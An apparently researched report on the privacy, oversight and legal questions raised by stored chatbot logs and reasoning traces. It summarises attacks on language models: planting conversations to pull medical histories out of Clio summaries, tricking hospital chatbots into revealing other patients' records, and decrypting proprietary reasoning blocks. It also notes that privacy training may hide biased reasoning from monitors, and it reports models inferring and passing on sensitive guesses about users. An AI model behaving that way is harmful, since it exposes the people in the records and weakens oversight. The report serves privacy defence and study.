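The shop can check whether replies are right by using a grader, a model that reads and scores them. It might give the grader the customer's message, the current policy and the reply, and ask whether the reply applied the correct time limit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record for the result, with a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. OpenTelemetry supplies only the format, so the shop has to choose and test the grader.

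The shop can correct the grader's totals by first testing it on conversations that people have already checked. Suppose the test shows that the grader catches 90 per cent of wrong refusals and wrongly fails 3 per cent of correct ones, and it then fails 60 refusals out of 1,000. If the true share of wrong refusals is *p*, then 0.06 = 0.9*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*), which makes *p* about 3.4 per cent, or about 34 refusals instead of 60. If the shop changes the grader's model or instructions, it has to measure these error rates again. Young's comparison of three ways of scoring the same traces showed how much such a change can alter the results.

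### Clustering conversations

A grader answers questions that the shop already knows to ask. Clustering can find problems nobody expected, by grouping similar conversations and describing each group. The best-documented system of this type comes from Anthropic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
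2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A further model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

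Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and go down to thousands of narrow ones.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, because they change topic more often than artificial ones do. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

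Analysing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so the shop could analyse its chatbot's 20,000 daily conversations for under $10 a day at 2024 prices. But if the descriptions cover only what customers asked for, wrongly refused refunds will be grouped with correctly refused ones, and the analysis might not find them. Asking the first model whether the customer disputed the answer would work better. With a minimum group size of 50, the 20 failures a day also could not form their own group until the shop combined three days of conversations.

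Clio protects privacy through several imperfect steps in sequence. Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees difficult to apply to a system that writes free text, so they audited 5,000 conversations instead and found no groups with private information in the final output. This is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations make far fewer groups. If there were 100 groups and each had a 3 per cent chance of containing private information, the audit would still find none about one time in twenty.

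*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when somebody tries to extract a secret from Clio, which an audit of ordinary conversations does not do. The test used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. The attacker could add conversations to the data and read the summaries. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target conversations, and was almost never wrong when confident. The final check by a model missed major leaks. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

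Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be, but acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Its third-party auditors reported that they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who can both plant conversations and read the published summaries.

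The attack matters less if only a shop's own administrators read the summaries, because a customer who planted conversations would never see them. It would matter if the shop published the summaries or shared them with a supplier.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a program publishes. Let *D* and *D′* be two logs that differ by a single conversation. A program *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

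Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + *δ*.

The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection, and *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is negligible, including a person's conversation makes any output at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Someone reading the output can therefore learn very little about whether the conversation was included, whatever else they know.

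Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise. If 312 conversations mentioned cracked goods, the shop could add a random number with an average size of 1/*ε*, which is 10 here, and publish 305. The noise would barely affect this total but could be larger than a count of 8. Protecting customers, and not just single conversations, requires more noise. If each customer has up to five conversations, its average size would be 50.

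*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations. It groups the conversations using differentially private clustering, then selects keywords that several conversations share. A language model writes each summary from those keywords. If only one customer mentioned a particular illness, it is very unlikely to appear in the summary, even if no model recognises it as private.

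Urania's developers have since used it to study requests to Google's image generator Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that an attack to detect whether a given conversation was in the data revealed little compared with the alternatives, and that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. Evaluators may like a summary made from common keywords because it is clear and general, so their preference doesn't show that Urania keeps the unusual details an investigator needs.

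*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) also describes a method in which the language model never reads the conversations. A trusted party first computes a differentially private statistical description of all the records, and the model only puts that description into words. Differential privacy still holds after any later processing that doesn't use the original data, so the model's output can't weaken the guarantee. Instructions hidden in a customer's message can't reach the model either.

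With differential privacy, the shop would lose most of the detail it needs for debugging, because the method suppresses whatever is rare. The shop could use differentially private summaries for reports to outsiders and let a few administrators study the underlying text. Differential privacy doesn't protect that text, which someone could still steal from storage.

### Deleting the records

Deleting a conversation is simple if its text is stored in only one place, separate from the request traces. If a customer asks a shop to delete a conversation, the shop can find the text by its conversation identifier and remove it. The request trace remains, with its timings, token counts and a broken link to the deleted text.

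Copies make a message hard to delete completely. If each turn's record includes the whole history, deleting the customer's first message from its own record leaves it in the records of the next four turns. A grader's explanation may also quote the message, and an administrator may have downloaded the conversation to a spreadsheet. The shop therefore has to give every derived record the same conversation identifier to be able to find them all. Destroying an encryption key makes only the copies encrypted with that key unreadable, so the spreadsheet would still be readable.

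The shop can test its deletion process with an invented conversation that contains a phrase no customer would use, such as "purple kettle seventeen". It lets the conversation pass through the whole pipeline, deletes it, then searches every system, including the backups, for the phrase.

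## What stored conversations and reasoning can expose

A search for a test phrase can miss private details that a chatbot's log records in other words. Suppose a customer explains that she is returning a faulty kettle after three weeks because she was in hospital for chemotherapy. The chatbot approves the refund without mentioning her illness. Its reasoning trace reads, "Customer has cancer, probably short of money. Faulty goods, limit is 30 days, approve. Don't mention the illness." The trace repeats the illness that the model deliberately left out of the reply and adds a guess about her finances.

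### Details repeated from the prompt

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat private details in their reasoning. The researchers combined 20 invented people, 26 details about each, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, into 4,160 prompts. Each prompt asked the model whether to share one detail and told it to use placeholders instead of real details in its reasoning. They tested 13 open-weight models, eight of them reasoning models. Despite the instruction, between 19 and 78 per cent of reasoning traces contained at least one real detail, depending on the reasoning model.

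The researchers also read 100 traces that contained private details. In about three-quarters of the leaks, the model simply repeated the detail the question was about, such as the user's age, before deciding whether to share it. When the researchers made three models reason for six times as long, the privacy of the answers improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private details rose by about 12. A company that checked only the answers would think longer reasoning had improved privacy and would miss that its logs had become more sensitive.

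The prompt already contained all these details. If a company stores prompts and traces together and the same people can read both, repeating the details in the trace exposes little new. The repetition matters when someone deletes the prompt but leaves the trace, or when someone who can read the trace isn't allowed to see the prompt.

A hospital chatbot that displays its reasoning could reveal one patient's records to another. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models the invented records of three people, including diagnoses and social security numbers, and told them to disclose each record only to its owner. A logged-in user then tried to get another person's record, for example by quoting a wrong number and asking the model to correct it. Across four families of reasoning models, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies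 contained protected details in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because ordinary patients wouldn't try to trick the chatbot. However, one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32 per cent of its replies even when the question had nothing to do with personal data.

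Asking a model to show its steps also brings out more personal details. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put 11 kinds of personal detail into prompts for six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, and then asked the models for those details. The models repeated them in 52.3 per cent of tests when the request was plain, and in 86.3 per cent when it asked for a list of reasoning steps. These figures show what a determined user could extract more than what an ordinary log contains. But Ahrend and colleagues also count as a possible attacker anyone who later gains access to stored logs, who could read whatever earlier users had drawn out.

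### Guesses about people

A trace can also contain private information that nobody typed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card identifying the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

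The researchers built 1,000 artificial tasks in which a model could combine harmless records into a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't require. They ran four models on the tasks with reasoning switched on. The conclusion appeared only slightly more often in the reasoning traces (82.4 per cent) than in the answers (81.4 per cent). But in 440 of the 4,000 outputs it appeared only in the trace, where a company that checked only the answers would have missed it. The researchers designed the tasks to make the sensitive conclusion possible, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants draw one.

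A chatbot's guess about a user can do harm even if it is wrong. For example, the chatbot might note that an employee is job-hunting because they mentioned a recruiter, but the recruiter might be an old friend. The employee can't correct the note without knowing that it exists.

A chatbot's refusal to answer can reveal private information. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether a person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused for 75 per cent of those who had one and 25 per cent of those who did not. It answered "no" for most of the people without a diagnosis. A redaction program would find no name or number to remove from a refusal, but anyone who knew this pattern could infer that the person was more likely to have a diagnosis.

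### Keeping details out of the trace

Green and colleagues used software to replace each private detail in a model's finished reasoning with a placeholder, then had the model answer from the edited version. On average, the privacy of the answers improved by only 3 percentage points, while the models became about 8 points less likely to share details they should have shared. An operator that only wants a safer log can avoid this drawback by letting the model answer first and then redacting the stored reasoning.

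Developers could instead train models to follow instructions about their reasoning. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small open-weight models on examples whose reasoning followed a set format or style, such as bullet points or the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the examples concerned privacy, but most of the models also became better at keeping secrets out of their reasoning when told to. On a test involving passwords, Qwen3 14B's privacy score rose from 41 to 93 per cent. It also improved at the password task itself, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 45 to 28 per cent.

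This kind of training might also hide evidence. A refund chatbot that had learned not to write "customer has cancer" could still treat ill customers differently, and an administrator who checked the traces would find no sign of it. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it might make traces harder to monitor, and they regard how much of this training is possible before that happens as an open question. Until this is known, restricting who can read a trace seems safer than training the model to leave things out.

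### Passwords in logs that users had cleaned

Developers sometimes publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and these logs can include the encrypted reasoning that providers send to customers' software. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover the text of this reasoning. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, the researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public repositories and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. The credentials included 62 access keys for software services and 33 passwords.

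Raymond (2026) reports in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the blocks came from 6,708 logs. Some users had removed a secret from the visible conversation, but it was still in the reasoning. The researchers found only about one item of personal information for every 860 blocks, but a single working password can be enough for a break-in. The people who published the logs had no practical way to check the reasoning for secrets, because they couldn't read or search the encrypted text.

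The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publishing. All three added protections, and the attacks in the paper no longer worked by late August, according to El Español's *Un grupo de expertos descifra los últimos modelos de razonamiento* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI closed a remaining gap in its protections on 23 October. These fixes don't protect text that somebody has already decoded, so Raymond advises developers who published such logs to check them for credentials and change any that might have been exposed.

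Deleting a secret from a log's visible text isn't enough, because the encrypted blocks may still contain it. Nobody can redact text they can't read, so anyone who wants to share a log should remove those blocks completely. A shop could also delete them from its own log once a conversation is over. It could then no longer continue from the old reasoning, but it wouldn't lose any evidence that its administrators could have read.

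A search can also miss readable traces. Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the models reasoned in English, sometimes translating German, French or Italian records. A hospital that searched its logs for a diagnosis in French would miss the English version. Deleting everything stored under a conversation's identifier is more reliable than searching for specific words.

### An open database and public links

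In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. Wiz needed only minutes to find it, according to *DeepSeek database exposed highly sensitive information* (Paganini, 2025), and DeepSeek promptly secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

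DeepSeek's users could not have prevented this except by writing less. The exposure also gave full control over database operations, so an intruder might have been able to change the logs as well as read them. A company that leaves its records open in this way puts its users' privacy at risk and makes the records less reliable as evidence.

People can also publish a conversation themselves without realising it. In July 2026, Reddit users found that search engines were listing Claude chats that people had shared by link. At least 200 were listed, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Some reportedly contained health records, private company documents and children's phone numbers. ETV Bharat's *Hundreds Of Personal Claude Chats Surfaced On Google Search Exposing Sensitive Information* (2026) describes similar cases from 2025, when search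 engines listed about 600 Claude chats and a researcher collected around 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Grok had the same problem that year.

Claude's sharing notice told people that anyone with the link could view the chat but didn't warn them about search engines. Anthropic told Android Authority that nobody could guess or discover a link unless people shared it (*Ever shared a Claude chat?*, 2026). Google said that website owners control whether search engines list their pages. Anthropic had asked search engines' software not to visit the shared chats. But the pages WIRED inspected lacked a separate instruction to keep them out of search results, according to OKdiario's *Hundreds of private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI*.

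Both companies could be right about how the links spread, but the design still depended on people keeping a web address secret. A shared chat also includes every message up to the moment of sharing, so someone who only wants to share the latest answer also shares whatever they wrote at the start. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, only members of the same organisation can open a shared chat. This is a much safer default, although it doesn't stop an employee's managers from seeing the chat.

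### The people in the log

Employees may worry more about readers inside the company than about strangers. A question about sick leave or how to complain about a manager is routine for a workplace assistant, but it could harm the employee if their manager read it. A log that only two people in the legal department can open is much less threatening than one every manager can search.

Employers sometimes have good reasons to read chats, such as finding out who leaked a contract. Using logs to judge staff in general is harder to defend. A manager who did this would see guesses like the one about job-hunting and might take them for facts.

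People who ask about an illness, a debt or a divorce often have to disclose private facts to get a useful answer. They can leave out their names, but a chatbot can't advise on two medicines without knowing which ones they are. Cox (2026) reports in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that the material search engines exposed in July 2026 also included a therapy app and a dashboard apparently made to analyse medical bills. Some people whose information was in such tools may never have used Claude.

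People who are only mentioned in a chat have the least control over what is stored. A child whose phone number is in a parent's chat, or a colleague quoted in a meeting transcript, probably doesn't know the record exists and so can't ask for its deletion. Even if they did ask, a search for their name would miss references like "my sister" or "the new accountant". Otroshi Shahreza's results suggest that if a patient asked a hospital to delete all her chats, her diagnosis might remain in the reasoning trace of another patient's conversation.

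### Whether people hold back

People who know that someone can read their chats might ask fewer or different questions. The chats that appeared in search results suggest that people write freely when they don't expect strangers to read them, but those chats don't show what the same people would have written after a clear warning.

An employer could fairly easily test whether a reminder that others can read their chats changes what staff ask about. It would tell all staff who can read their chats, then show a randomly chosen half a reminder above the text box. Software could count how many people in each half asked about health, pay or complaints, without anyone reading the conversations. If 20 per cent of 1,000 employees did so without the reminder and 15 per cent of another 1,000 did so with it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

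A fall like this could mean that some employees stopped asking and lost useful advice as a result. Others may have taken the same questions to a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the employer's records look less sensitive only because the sensitive chats had moved elsewhere. A short anonymous survey could help show how much each explains the fall.

### Harm that nobody recorded

The people a log exposes may also need it as evidence. An employee wrongly accused of leaking a contract could use the log to show that they never opened the document. A patient who received dangerous advice could prove what the chatbot wrote and what information it had about their condition. A screenshot would help, but it would omit the system prompt and retrieved documents, and the company could dispute that it was genuine.

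A company that deletes its logs also deletes evidence against itself. Privacy may be its real reason for keeping no records, but the deletion also benefits the company. If the shop deletes its conversation about a delivery date with the customer who had the cracked kettle, the customer gains little privacy and loses the best evidence that the refusal was wrong.

Encryption can cause the same conflict. In early June 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex began encrypting the instructions that a main agent passes to its helpers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Developers who opened the session history saw an unreadable string instead of the task description, so they could no longer check what their agent had delegated. OpenAI didn't explain the change, but The Decoder considered privacy and protection against copying plausible reasons. OpenAI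 apparently made the instructions readable again for GPT-5.5, but not for the larger GPT-5.6 models. One developer asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on the user's computer, which would let developers check the instructions without requiring OpenAI to keep them.

### What each remedy gives up

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep conversations, so nobody can later steal them from the provider, but the provider also can't use them to reconstruct a fault or investigate misuse. The arrangement doesn't cover the operator's own log, and it may not bind every company that handles the request.

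HD Moore of the security company Dragos tested such promises between July and November 2026. He sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials and web addresses that would reveal which request had leaked. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that resellers could use ordinary logging features to read and keep prompts. Moore also found signs of break-ins at three or more hosting providers, and thieves tried some of the fake credentials within hours. Zero data retention offers little protection against someone who copies prompts as they arrive.

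Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Software might open a link while processing a request, so this alone doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that somebody opened links several days after Moore sent them with a zero-retention setting, which is stronger evidence of storage. The experiment doesn't show that all providers behave this way. Moore recommends running the model oneself or, failing that, dealing directly with a major provider.

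Short retention limits how much a thief can take. A shop with 100,000 turns a day would have 3 million in its log if it kept them for 30 days, and 18 million if it kept them for 180. But with the 30-day limit, it would lose the evidence of any mistake that took months to surface. If users can't delete single records, anything they shared by mistake also stays stored until the retention period ends. In April 2026, *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found no way for ordinary users to delete one coding-agent transcript from a provider's servers. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they could only opt out of helping to improve the models and wait for a 30-day period to end, or delete their accounts.

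With user-held logs, each person keeps their own record and the company keeps none. A manager can't browse the chats, and no single break-in exposes everyone's. However, an administrator could no longer see that 1,000 customers had received the same wrong refusal, and users could lose or alter their copies. A digital signature from the company would show whether anyone had changed the text since it was issued. User-held logs do little to protect third parties, whose details may end up on the device of someone they are in dispute with.

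When a company allows access only for cause, it keeps the whole log, but anyone who wants to read a conversation has to give a reason and get a second person's approval. The system records both names. This preserves the most evidence, but a thief could still steal the whole log. It also prevents administrators from finding unexpected problems by browsing, although summaries of many conversations can partly make up for that.

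| Remedy | Main protection | What it gives up | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Provider has no old conversations to lose | Provider's help with faults and misuse | Operator's log; prompts copied on the way |
| Short retention | A thief gets fewer conversations | Evidence of mistakes found late | Recent conversations |
| User-held logs | Managers can't browse; no central store | Patterns across many users | Copies on users' devices |
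| Access only for cause | Staff can't read out of curiosity | Speed; discoveries made by browsing | The whole log, if someone bypasses the lock |

The shop could combine these remedies by arranging zero data retention with its provider, keeping its own log for 60 days with access only for cause, and letting customers download a signed copy of each exchange. Sixty days would cover the 30-day limit for faulty goods and leave another month for complaints. The shop could delete readable reasoning sooner than replies, unless somebody had flagged the conversation, because the reasoning is more likely to contain guesses about the customer. A chatbot that gives mental-health advice would need a different balance, because both a leak and bad advice that nobody can trace could do far more harm there.

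## What the law requires to be kept, disclosed and deleted

The law limits a business's choice of how long to keep a chatbot's logs and reasoning, because some rules set a minimum period for keeping records and others require deletion. Neither of the EU's two main laws on the subject, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mentions a model's reasoning trace. Whether they require anyone to keep or disclose a trace depends on how a court would read broader words such as "events" and "logic".

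### Automatic logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, and most chatbots aren't high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Handling retail refunds isn't on the list. A chatbot that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that only tells them when the office opens is not. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task within a listed area can also fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

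*Article 12*, the main logging rule, published online by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and check how it operates in use.

Article 12 requires only that a system can produce logs. The duty to keep them comes from Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, and from paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19 binds the system's provider, and Article 26 binds its deployer, the Act's word for an operator. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents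 that financial services law already requires of them.

According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a "provider" under the Act can be any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and gives it the bank's name is probably the chatbot's provider as well as its deployer, in which case it couldn't leave responsibility for the logs to OpenAI.

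None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system put into service before the relevant date is exempt until the company significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches a credit chatbot in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years, unless replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

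### Whether a reasoning trace is an event

The argument for treating a trace as an event is based on the purposes in Article 12. If a recruitment chatbot writes "gap in 2023, probably ill" in its trace and rejects the applicant, the trace reveals a risk that isn't visible in the CV or the rejection. The system also generates the trace automatically every time it runs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* gives this broad reading some support. It argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. But the record it describes as missing is about how people and the system worked together, so the paper doesn't show that the log must include the model's own reasoning.

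The wording of Article 12 supports a narrower reading. An "event" is ordinarily something that happens at a particular time, such as a request, a lookup or a refusal. On that reading, the log would have to show at most that the model had reasoned, not what it wrote. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those systems must log the period of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even for these very intrusive systems, the list does not include how the software arrived at the match. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise interprets the article as calling for a log of each run of the model, with information about that run.

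The narrow reading is stronger, but a company that stores traces anyway may not be free to delete them when it likes. If its system automatically writes readable traces into the same log as its tool calls, an authority could reasonably treat them as part of the log and expect them to be there six months later. A company that never captured traces would be safer, provided its other records were good enough to identify risks. The Act may therefore discourage some companies from capturing reasoning at all.

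The phrase "under their control" is harder to apply to encrypted reasoning. A bank that stores the encrypted blocks controls the files but not their contents, and the phrase could refer to either.

### Explanations of decisions

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to letting people find out why a chatbot gave its answer. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III, even if an employee makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then get a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

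A bank could comply without a reasoning trace. It might write, "The system estimated that you could afford €240 a month. An employee refused the loan because the repayments would be €310."

It is uncertain whether this right already applies. Article 86 appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. However, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to explain before then. Its customer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

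### What the GDPR says about stored text

The GDPR covers far more chatbots than the AI Act's logging rules do, because it applies whenever an organisation processes information about an identifiable person. The shop's refund chatbot is therefore covered. Under Article 5, the shop may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The shop could probably defend its 60-day retention period, but keeping everything for six years in case it proves useful would be much harder to justify.

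Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when a company no longer needs it or never had a lawful reason to hold it. A company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. A customer who sues a shop over a kettle, for instance, probably can't make the shop delete their chatbot conversation about it.

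Article 15 gives people access to their personal data and a copy of it. This probably includes personal details in a readable reasoning trace. "Customer has cancer, probably short of money" is information about the customer, even though a model generated it. She might not get the whole trace, because she is entitled to a copy of her data, and to whole documents only when she needs them to understand that data. The shop could give her the sentence about her illness but remove its instruction about vouchers.

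If the shop uses a hosted model, it may hold only an encrypted copy. Sending her that copy wouldn't satisfy the GDPR, which requires an intelligible answer. It's less clear whether the shop would have to ask the provider to decrypt it. The GDPR was written before reasoning models existed, so an authority that received such a request would have to apply general principles.

### An explanation of what was actually applied

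The leading case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

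In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted CK's right under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information. The CJEU required less detail. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex they are.

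A raw trace meets this standard poorly. It can run to thousands of words, so it may fail for the same reason as a description of every step. It may also be unfaithful. If a bank gave a customer a trace that attributed the decision to her income when the model had actually relied on her postcode, the bank would be repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake with a more convincing text. A summary of the trace would be shorter but no more reliable. The bank could still use a trace as one piece of evidence in working out its explanation, if it tests whether the trace is accurate.

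The CJEU also suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by experiment. Suppose its chatbot refuses a loan to someone who earns €1,600 a month. The bank runs the application 50 times with that income and 50 times with €1,900, and gets 49 refusals at the lower income and 3 at the higher. It can truthfully tell the applicant that another €300 a month would probably have been enough. It would also have to vary other details, in case they affected the result too.

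Trade secrecy isn't automatically a reason to refuse the request. A company that relies on it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A bank therefore couldn't deny access solely because its model provider keeps reasoning secret.

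The right to this explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Software can count as the decision-maker even when another company acts on its result. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Refusing a kettle refund is probably not significant enough, so the customer could ask for a copy of her data but not for an explanation of the logic.

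### American rules for brokers and employers

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, and its record-keeping duties vary by sector. Some of the strictest apply to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep the business communications they send and receive for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, applies its rules on supervision and communications whether a person or a program writes the message. If a broker's chatbot tells a customer that a fund is low-risk, the firm has to keep that reply.

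The SEC's rule also covers internal memos and messages, but a hidden trace that nobody receives is hard to call a communication. A reasoning summary on the customer's screen is much easier to call one, because the firm has sent it. A broker that shows customers its chatbot's reasoning therefore probably has to keep what it showed for three years, while a broker that hides the reasoning may not have to keep it.

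California's employment regulations have a wider scope. Since October 2025, they have required employers that use automated systems in decisions such as hiring to keep the systems' input data and the resulting data for four years. A recruitment chatbot's stored trace fits "data resulting from" a system more naturally than it fits the AI Act's "events". An employer that receives only a summary of the trace could hardly be required to keep the full version.

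California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires much less. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This reporting duty requires them to count the referrals but not to keep the conversations.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

A lawsuit can force a company to keep data it would normally delete, including data that users asked it to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI products. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero data retention.

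OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally approved the change in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 may therefore have had less privacy than someone who deleted one that October.

The parties also argued over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the publishers asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, at most about 0.2 per cent of the tens of billions the company had preserved. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed searching the sample and producing only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

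Wang reasoned that chats containing none of the publishers' text were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought it was protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are tapped. That distinction is fair but limited, because few people who ask a chatbot about an illness expect a newspaper's lawyers to receive the question.

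In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of destroying evidence by deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). On 14 August it told the court that it had not violated the preservation order. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats.

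The dispute over sanctions appears to be unresolved. At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

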